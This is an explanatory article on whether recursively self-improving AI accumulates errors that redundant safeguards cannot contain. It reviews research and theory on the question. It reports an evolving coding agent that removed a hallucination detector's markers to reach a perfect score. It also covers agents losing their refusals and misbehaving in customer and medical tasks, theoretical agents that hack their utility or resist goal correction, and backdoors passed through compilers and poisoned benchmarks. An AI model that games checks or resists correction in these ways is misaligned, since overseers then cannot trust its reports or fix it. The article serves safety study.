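# Recursively self-improving AGI, runaway risk and the limits of redundancy

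## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a more capable version of itself, or a successor, which then does the same. Researchers have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly as a route to machines far more intelligent than people. Some also argue that a system able to rewrite itself would pass its errors on to each new version, that the errors would grow, and that backup safeguards could not stop them. Critics answer that self-improvement would be slow and would run into limits, leaving people time to find and repair the errors.

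### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program can beat every human player but cannot book a train ticket. An AGI would have the breadth of a competent office assistant, who can book the ticket, write a complaint, and learn new accounting software.

Self-modification is any change a system makes to what determines its own later behaviour, whether or not the change is an improvement. A person modifies herself by learning to type, and also by taking up smoking. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) uses the word more narrowly, for changes that improve nothing, such as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to hide from detection software.

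Recursive self-improvement requires much more, because the system has to get better at getting better. A toolmaker who uses her lathe to build a more precise lathe, and that one to build a third, is doing something similar. For Yampolskiy, a system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not just acquire more of the kind it already has. Each pass of the loop, from one version to the next, is a generation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares the loop to tracing one's ancestors by finding the parents, then their parents. He adds that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", and then descendants a few generations later could differ a good deal from the original system.

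The remaining terms come from safety engineering. Redundancy means having more than one component or safeguard able to do the same job, so that if one fails another can take over, as with a spare tyre. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that harm follows only if all of them fail, as with pills kept in a childproof bottle inside a locked cabinet. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, use a nuclear plant to show that the worst outcome people expect depends on which layers they assume will work. If the cooling system malfunctions, one engineer might expect to lose a day of production at worst, because the backup cooling will take over. Another might allow for the backup failing too, and expect to lose the reactor core while the containment protects everyone outside. If the containment also fails, the meltdown could harm millions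 of people.

A system's attack surface is all the points where someone can tamper with it or make it misbehave. For a house, these include the doors and windows. Redundancy can enlarge the attack surface. For example, a spare key under the doormat protects the owner against losing the first, but a burglar could find it and use it to get in.

### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The system can change what determines its own behaviour.
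2. Some of the changes will not be the intended ones.
3. The changed system makes the next changes, so errors feed forward from generation to generation and can grow.
4. Redundant safeguards share failures with one another, or add new ones.
5. All this outruns correction.

If all five hold, no arrangement of safeguards will contain the system for long. Programmers already know that software can change itself and that some changes go wrong. The trouble starts when the faulty version also writes its replacement.

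Yampolskiy describes how bugs could accumulate across versions of a program, much as mutations do in living things. A bug that does not hurt performance is very hard to detect, so it survives into the next version, where later bugs build on it. At some critical mass, the program malfunctions, misjudges the quality of the versions it is producing, or breaks down completely. Misjudgement matters most here, because the fault is then in the part of the loop meant to catch faults.

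Yampolskiy, however, lists accumulated error among the obstacles to self-improvement. If errors made a program break down completely, it would stop improving, and the runaway process would end before it got far. So the argument depends on errors that leave the system's abilities intact while its behaviour moves away from what people intended. Such a departure is called drift when it builds up gradually over several generations.

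Anthropic, a leading AI company, has raised the same possibility about its own products. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their makers intended, "could compound as the models build their successors". Favaro and Clark present this as one possible future and have no measurements of such compounding. They also say that well-aligned models might find solutions that people have not yet found.

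Engineers who cannot find every fault usually add a second component to cover for the first. This redundancy can fail because both components may break down for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Added components also bring problems of their own. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that well-meant safety measures can make accidents more likely by increasing coupling, which is how directly and quickly a fault in one part of a system affects the others. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Williams and Yampolskiy still consider redundancy useful. When operators cannot take an AI system offline and would struggle to correct its failures, they recommend a backup that does not use AI.

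Williams and Yampolskiy name four things that decide whether people can step in and repair a malfunction before it becomes an accident: the delay between what the AI does and its effect, how well operators can see the state of the system, how attentive they are, and whether they can fix the problem once they have identified it. Automated stock trading does badly on the first, since a market can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before anyone realises something is wrong. A self-improving AGI might do badly on all four, though nothing in the definition guarantees it. Recursive self-improvement could take a year per generation or an hour, and a year leaves far more time for repair.

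### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a self-improvement loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the abstract that accompanies Virginia Tech's copy of the paper, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to predict how: "who am I to guess what principles they will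 devise?"

Good's argument concerns speed. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise it as machines "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates it as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. In Yampolskiy's account, if each system can build a slightly more capable successor, the result after enough generations is superintelligent. The chain holds only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

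The argument about error concerns how faults, rather than ability, change through the same loop, so Chalmers's reasoning does not automatically apply. His reasoning extends to any property that rises with the ability to design (Yampolskiy jokes about an "explosion of funniness"). Faults may not be such a property. A better designer might make fewer mistakes, in which case the number of faults would fall as ability grew. Someone can therefore believe in Good's explosion and consistently expect it to happen without faults accumulating. Errors could also accumulate in a system whose abilities barely improve.

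Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for the system that would start Good's loop. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many such ideas developed, defines it as an AGI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought that AIs might far surpass the human level, and do so very quickly by human standards. He advised designers to assume that nobody could constrain such a system by force. He also ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long term. He based his distrust of external barriers on the system's intelligence, not on the idea that safeguards fail together.

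Yampolskiy took the pessimism further. In a 2015 paper, he called recursive self-improvement unproven and spent much of the paper on reasons it might not work. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled" and treated a recursively self-improving superintelligence as the likely worst case. He thinks people can hope for safer AI at best, never completely safe AI. His standard is strict, since he holds that partial safety does not exist where human survival is at stake and that any remaining chance of failure counts as failure. A reader who would settle for a very small risk can accept much of his evidence without his conclusion.

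Williams and Yampolskiy brought the accident theory into the argument in 2021. They mostly apply it to present-day systems, including a robot vacuum cleaner and Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech. They write that AGI cannot be confined indefinitely, but that with strong security people could benefit from a contained AGI in a limited capacity. Remmelt Ellen, by contrast, argues that lasting control is impossible altogether.

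### Editing one's own code and building a successor

In most of the early writing, the self-improving system is a single program that opens its own source code, rewrites part of it and runs the result. Because source code is text, a programmer with both versions can at least compare them line by line.

Today's leading systems are large language models, whose behaviour comes mainly from their weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These models help people build the next model by writing code and running experiments. Nobody improves a model by editing its weights one at a time. In a halfway case, a model rewrites its scaffold (the software around it, such as its prompts, tools and memory) but leaves its weights unchanged.

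No published system builds its successor without people. Anthropic said in June 2026, "We are not there yet." Its Claude models write most of the code its staff merge, but the staff still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement direct when the system makes all the modifications itself, and indirect when it involves a team of people and machines, or several machines together. In 2015 he doubted that the work of human programmers with steadily improving tools counted as recursive self-improvement at all, since the programmers themselves were not improving.

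The difference affects how errors would spread. When a program edits itself, the change can take effect at once. A successor has to be trained first, which takes time, and its makers can test it against the old model before they let it do anything. Both points favour the critics. But an error in a successor need not appear in any code a person could read. It can enter through training data that an earlier model wrote, or through a test that an earlier model marked. Some of this overlap already exists at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to a codebase that Claude largely writes, and a Claude judge decides which coding sessions count as successes in the company's statistics. If the models share a blind spot, the writer, the reviewer and the judge may all miss the same fault.

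### What the critics reject

Few people deny that a system could change itself, but some designers would forbid it to change the parts that matter (premise 1), such as its encoded goals or the module that verifies new versions. They would let the rest evolve. Yampolskiy leaves open whether such parts must stay unchanged, and he expects a system that grows more rational to remove constraints its programmers built in.

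There is a more optimistic argument against premise 2, the claim that changes will go astray. According to one version of the seed AI entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, a seed AI with a friendly goal would not want a modification that it predicted would alter that goal, and so would not make it. This depends on how well the AI can predict the effects of its modifications. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that a system that understands itself completely at first may lose that ability as it grows more complex.

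One engineering reply is to test every version before it builds the next, so that errors die out instead of growing (premise 3). There is at least one estimate of how much such checking catches. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Skilled engineers had already missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but about two thirds would still have got through.

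Students of high-reliability organisations dispute the claim about safeguards (premise 4). They study organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods without major accidents, and Williams and Yampolskiy report that they list redundancy among the traits such organisations share. Samir Shrivastava and colleagues, whom Williams and Yampolskiy also discuss, add that an accident can be inevitable in theory yet not happen while the system is in use. This is a good answer to Perrow for a plant with a fixed design and a planned closing date. It applies less well to a system that keeps redesigning itself, because the safety record of one generation may be weak evidence of how safe the next will be.

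Although Yudkowsky is alarmed about AGI, he objects to concluding from the difficulty of control that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes at length a passage in which Yudkowsky points out that an impossibility claim covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

The largest group doubts the pace (premise 5). The AI researcher Toby Walsh accepts that machines may surpass people but doubts that runaway exponential growth would follow. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that he had made similar arguments but still leans towards the runaway outcome. J. Storrs Hall notes that if people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build another equal, but it does not follow that either could improve without limit. Zittrain reports another doubt, that language models are fundamentally pattern-matchers and poorly suited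 to the conceptual leaps that improvement requires.

Even if these critics are right about the pace, the claims about error could still hold. A loop that yields small gains still passes on its faults, and extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for them. The risk also depends on what is slowing the loop. A shortage of chips slows everything down without weakening the checks. Anthropic reports a different bottleneck in its own work, human code review, which is one of the places where people catch errors. A company that hands this review to the model gains speed but may lose the one check that does not share the model's blind spots.

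## How could a system that can edit its own code change in ways nobody intended?

A self-modifying system can acquire faults that later versions inherit in at least four ways. It can make an ordinary programming mistake, or a change that raises its test score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. Training on narrow data can alter its behaviour in areas the data didn't cover, and an outsider can plant a flaw that the system then passes on. Researchers have produced all four in experiments, with systems far less capable than an AGI.

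### What present systems change

A system built on a language model has four parts that could change from one version to the next: the scaffold, the training data and code, the weights, and the test that decides which version to keep. The scaffold is the easiest to change, and most experiments change nothing else. They use agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands or editing files. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that writes new tools for itself while fixing software. Another, Gödel Agent, replaces parts of its own program while it runs.

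Some smaller models also change their own weights by producing the data they then train on. In the Absolute Zero method, a single model invents coding problems and tries to solve them. A computer checks the answers by running the code, and training rewards the model for correct ones. A system that also rewrote its training code would be closer to building its own successor. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility but leaves it for future work because training a large model takes so much computing.

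Designers have mostly prevented the system from changing the test used to score it. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues built could not change the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, as systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such a system can change how it looks for improvements, though people may still choose the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) used to score the result.

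Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, express the process in one line:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the agent at task i, made up of its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out its steps). The record of what it did on the task is τᵢ, and the feedback it received is rᵢ. The update rule f turns these into the next version of the agent. Designers choose f to maximize the agent's total performance over many tasks. The rule is not part of θ, so in this description the agent cannot change it. But if the performance measure leaves out a behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, that behavior can get worse without the rule correcting it.

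Nearly all the evidence comes from systems that edited a scaffold around a fixed model or retrained a fairly small one. These systems worked on narrow tasks, mostly programming, while researchers watched. Such experiments can show that unintended changes happen and how, but researchers can't use them to predict how often an AGI would make such changes or whether its makers would notice.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

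Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility, a numerical measure of how well it achieves its goals. It therefore could not accidentally make itself worse by that measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one coding agent and hinder another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes a change and then tests it, which is far more practical, but the tests can reveal problems only in the tasks they cover.

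The search starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The system archives every working agent it produces. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code to make a new agent. The new agent then attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a set of 200.

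An agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, much as a plant breeder might keep a variety with poor fruit because it survives frost and could be useful in a later cross. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder, and the system produced weaker agents.

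After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real open-source software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to attempt a task several times and pick the best attempt. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original agent solving 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

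These look like real improvements at programming. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better programmer is also better at modifying itself, since modifying itself is a programming task. That is reasonable for ability, but the score does not measure whether an agent is safe, and they warn that the loop could amplify misalignment if the benchmark omits properties people care about. They ran the agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do), set time limits, and monitored the code changes. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents the search produced.

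### Ordinary bugs

An agent that edits its own code can break itself. The new code may fail to run, or the agent may lose the ability to edit files. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards such agents, because an agent that cannot edit code cannot produce offspring. Yampolskiy expected these errors to halt self-improvement. They are easy to catch because they damage the ability the test measures.

Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks to look for bugs that would not change a score. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file into a folder, and the agent could write a tool for the job and keep it. The second task looked similar but carried a security risk. For instance, someone might have built the archive so that a carelessly written tool would write outside the folder and into the computer's system files.

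Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In roughly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was faulty. In the others, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. With only 25 pairs, each pair accounts for four percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest unsafe rate, also judged every result, including its own.

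One agent outside the main test wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool worked as written both times. An inspector who had checked it on the customer records would probably have approved it.

### Scores that rise without the quality

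In a separate experiment from the one that produced the 50% score, Zhang and colleagues used their system to try to reduce false reports of tool use. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold put markers in its log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

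Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points. In a 150-round run, one agent reached 1.67 by honest means, and its lineage had tried fixes such as deleting invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

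The agent may not have intended to cheat. A comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which a programmer might make just to tidy up. The search rewards a high score whatever the reason for the change. Zhang and colleagues connect the episode to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. Gaming was more common when they left the code visible, so hiding it helps, though it was not enough here. One run on three tasks gives little idea of how often this would happen elsewhere.

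An agent's memory can mislead it in a similar way. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions and their ratings, then set them new cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. A customer service agent that saw high ratings for refunds began offering refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose record favoured reassurance told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models repeated the kinds of action that had been rated highly, at the expense of the people they were serving. Without the memories, none of the seven models behaved unsafely in any of the cases.

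The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the 60% doesn't measure how often misleading ones would arise naturally. They also ran a simulation in which a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until about round 60, when a single bad lesson changed its behavior. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

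Shao and colleagues then studied workflows. They used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that scores best on a benchmark, to improve a coding agent over 20 rounds. The winning workflow made three independent attempts at each task and chose among the answers. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this is a common and seemingly harmless way to get more reliable answers. The selection step tended to select detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can also be the most harmful. The original agent was already unsafe, but a search aimed only at coding performance removed most of its refusals.

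### Side effects of narrow training

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour in very different ones. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which researchers reported in 2025. They finetuned a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples of insecure computer code, and it began to behave badly in unrelated areas. They had chosen bad examples deliberately, but a self-improving system might train on data that contains none.

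Shao and colleagues studied that case, calling self-improvement that unintentionally goes astray "misevolution". They tested versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, that had trained themselves on coding problems using a method called Absolute Zero. After self-training, all of them gave more unsafe responses on standard tests of harmful requests. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the models and checked them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

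Some of these were base models, which have not had the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so their decline is weaker evidence that self-improvement erodes that training. But Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions. They also tested an agent that operates a computer and trains on its own recent failures. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

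An agent can become less cautious without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a much larger Qwen model, work through SWE-bench three times and write down strategies that had helped. Before it had these notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With them, it refused 54.4%, produced working malicious code for 20.6% (up from 0.6%), and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

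*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience, and that the main cause was experience of carrying out tasks. An agent whose notes only describe completing tasks has many examples of going ahead and none of stopping, so it may be slow to refuse a request. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they then refused harmless requests as well. The longest runs lasted 800 steps, and an agent in everyday use might go on learning for much longer.

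Shao and colleagues tried three deliberately simple remedies. When they told the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding an instruction to consider safety to the choosing step of the AFlow workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. After a short course of safety training, one of the self-trained Qwen models gave safe responses 62.75% of the time, up from 59.5%. None of the remedies restored safety to its starting level, but most were only a sentence or two of instructions, so stronger ones might do better.

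### Traits passed through training data

In 2025 researchers reported that when one model writes training data for another, it can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then finetune a second model, the student, on the 10,000 or so that remain. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before, although it saw only numbers from the teacher.

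Ordinary text can also carry the effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that preferred a particular animal to reword passages without changing their meaning. Student models trained on the rewordings became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the animal, even when the passages expressed dislike of it. Gisler and colleagues conclude that people cannot detect such a trait by inspecting the data's content. They add that earlier studies passed on misaligned behaviour in this way, as well as animal preferences.

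If this were common, it would be a serious problem for anyone who trains a model on another model's output. Nief and colleagues found the effect much more fragile than the early reports suggested. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on, weaker with a very small or very large one, and absent when they finetuned all the weights.

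The student also had to be in familiar circumstances. In one test, the researchers trained students with Qwen's usual opening instruction, which tells the model its name and maker. When the instruction was present, 50.4% of the students' answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, compared with 12.9% when it was absent and 8.9% before any training.

The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, which is reassuring for a company that trains a successor that way but less so for the many developers who use LoRA. One of the original results also remains unexplained. The 2025 researchers reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they finetuned through the company's own service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies.

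### Flaws planted by an outsider

An agent that searches the internet for useful code may find code that someone has tampered with. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, the same model refused 69% of the time. This suggests it could detect many of the problems but seldom checked for them unless instructed to.

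A planted flaw is more troubling if later versions inherit it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how a program could pass on a flaw that nobody could find by reading its code. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version translates the source code of the next, much as one AI model might help to build another.

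Thompson began with a harmless change. He wanted his compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The old compiler could not interpret the symbol, so he first wrote the number 11 into the source code and compiled it. The resulting compiler could interpret the symbol, so he could then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Every later compiler would get the number from the binary code of the one before it, even though the number no longer appeared anywhere in the source.

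A flaw can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was translating its own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed both alterations from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source code still produced a compiler with both alterations.

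Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, however carefully they read the source. He also remarked that people would call the first alteration a bug if he had not made it on purpose. Compilers can also inherit accidental mistakes. If he had typed 12 instead of 11 for the vertical tab and not noticed, the source code would have looked correct after he deleted the number, but each compiler would have passed the mistake to the next.

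This makes comparing a program's old and new source code a weaker safeguard, because the comparison is only as reliable as the tools that turn the source into a running program.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that a poisoned benchmark can cause some self-modifying coding agents to evolve into versions that write insecure code. Unlike Thompson's alteration, the attack did not always work, and success varied with the flaw, the benchmark and the model. It worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers changed part of that system, which an outsider could not do. They studied three research systems, all with fixed models, and did not test whether the attack would still work if the poisoned tasks were a small part of a large, otherwise sound benchmark.

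As far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody yet uses these research systems to write software for real products. But Anthropic's commercial coding agent, Claude Code, already writes much of its own next version under human review.

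## Do errors die out or grow as a system rewrites itself?

Experiments on self-modifying agents show how a fault can get into a system, but few ran long enough to show what happens to it many generations later. Researchers have mostly used mathematics to study these long-term effects, and their results depend heavily on whether the system chooses its modifications perfectly or only very well.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

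Omohundro (2008) gave the main reason for optimism in *The Basic AI Drives*, although he was writing about dangers. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve their own goals unless their designers counteract this. As with the seed AI with a friendly goal, a machine built to make paperclips would not choose to want staples instead, because it predicts that fewer paperclips would result. If this is right, an agent would itself block the kind of drift people worry about most.

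Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and found that it holds only for agents built in a particular way. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less, by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, the next step's score carries 90% of the weight of the present one, the score after that carries 81%, and so on. A perfect score at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10.

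Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with the utility function it will have at that time. It uses the bug because that guarantees it the full 10, and afterwards it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so it can keep collecting its score, and people might struggle to stop it.

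An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, however it modifies itself. It is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may do so by accident and end up with a much worse policy.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how its modified self would behave. It foresees that a player who gets full marks for any move will play badly, so it gives that future a low score and does not exploit the bug.

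For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that every later policy does as well as the first one, provided the first was optimal. An agent with an optimal policy can always keep it, and switching to a successor that would do worse in a situation that could actually arise would lower the expected score. The agent therefore chooses only optimal successors, and the same reasoning applies to each successor's choice. The agent may still change itself, for instance to compute faster, but only in ways that do no harm by its original standard. The theorem assumes the agent can make any modification at any moment, so it also covers agents with less power to modify themselves.

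The theorem is reassuring about goal drift but less reassuring about whether errors can be corrected. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent preserves the mistake and resists their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its values gradually might modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports the state of the board so that it receives false reports of victory. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows what each modification will do, which is a strong assumption for an agent rewriting its own program.

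### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real system chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but let the agent fall slightly short. At the start, its choices cost it at most ε of the total discounted score it could expect. They then asked how far the agent in force at step t might fall behind one that had kept the original policy, counting from step t onwards. In the worst case, the loss is

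min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

give or take a constant factor. Take ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so that the most an agent can lose is 10. The worst-case loss is 0.01 at step 1 and about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it has reached 10, and everything the agent could have achieved is gone.

Errors can grow because the agent discounts future losses. When the agent looks ahead from step 1, a loss of δ at step t counts as only δ·γ^(t−1). The agent still qualifies as nearly optimal as long as this discounted loss stays below ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

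Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that behaves this way, handing over to a new policy at every step. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies get a perfect score and all later ones get zero. Measured from step 1, the loss from this failure is less than 0.01 because it is so far away. The growth in the formula can therefore come from one large failure that the agent hardly counts at first and that gets nearer with every step, rather than from small bugs causing larger ones.

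Making the agent ten times as accurate, with ε = 0.001, delays the total loss only from step 67 to step 89. Making it more patient delays the loss much longer, to about step 690 if γ = 0.99 and the initial shortfall stays the same share of the attainable score.

If an agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs, its loss does not keep growing as it modifies itself. When its utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities it assigns to events can cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65. In both cases the agent does the best it can by its goals and beliefs, so it has no reason to turn itself into something that pursues those goals less well. The agent that makes imperfect choices starts with the smallest loss of the three, but its loss exceeds that of the agent with the wrong utility function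 from around step 30.

This contrast is striking because people who worry about AI usually worry about slightly wrong goals. But it depends on several strong assumptions. The formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent of this kind would do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody outside it notices problems and corrects them. They suggest studying agents whose errors vary at random, which might give a milder result.

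The comparison is also limited because it requires the self-modifying agent to be nearly optimal only at the start. A program that never changed could also be set to fail at step 67 and still look nearly optimal at step 1. If each new version, judged separately, had to come within 0.01 of the best, the loss could never exceed 0.01. The theorem rules out relying on a predecessor's good record. Somebody would have to check each new version against the standard, in practice by some means other than the agent's own fallible judgement.

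An agent that really cares less about the distant future has lost almost nothing by its own measure. But designers often add a discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and the people who have to live with the system at step 67 will not discount their own losses.

### Accepting only proven changes

If the danger lies in choosing bad successors, a designer could accept only proven improvements, as in the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts, one that interacts with the world and one that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. These describe the machine's hardware, its initial program, what is known about its environment, and the utility it should maximise, taking into account the computing time it uses.

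The proof searcher looks for a piece of code together with a proof that running the code now would bring more utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, it runs the code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search, so the machine makes a change only when it has proved that waiting for a better one is not worth it. It can extend a proof only by a few fixed operations, which cannot add a false step.

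A machine that required a proof before each change to itself would make no mistakes in choosing a successor, as long as its axioms were true. If they were false, every later change could rest on the same false premise, even with a valid proof each time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises this objection, arguing that an agent cannot prove anything about the outside world without assuming how likely various observations are and how reliable its own memory is. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so a proof about the world is no more trustworthy than a statistical estimate.

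A Gödel machine would also have to pass up many good changes. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time cannot find every proof that exists. Schmidhuber was not much troubled by the first limit, since people could not prove such statements either, though people usually change programs without waiting for proof.

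A more specific difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let Σ be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic. In the form that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives, the theorem is:

If Σ proves "if Σ proves X, then X", then Σ proves X.

Let X be "0 = 1", which a consistent system never proves. By Löb's theorem, it therefore cannot prove "if Σ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. That statement amounts only to the claim that Σ will never prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

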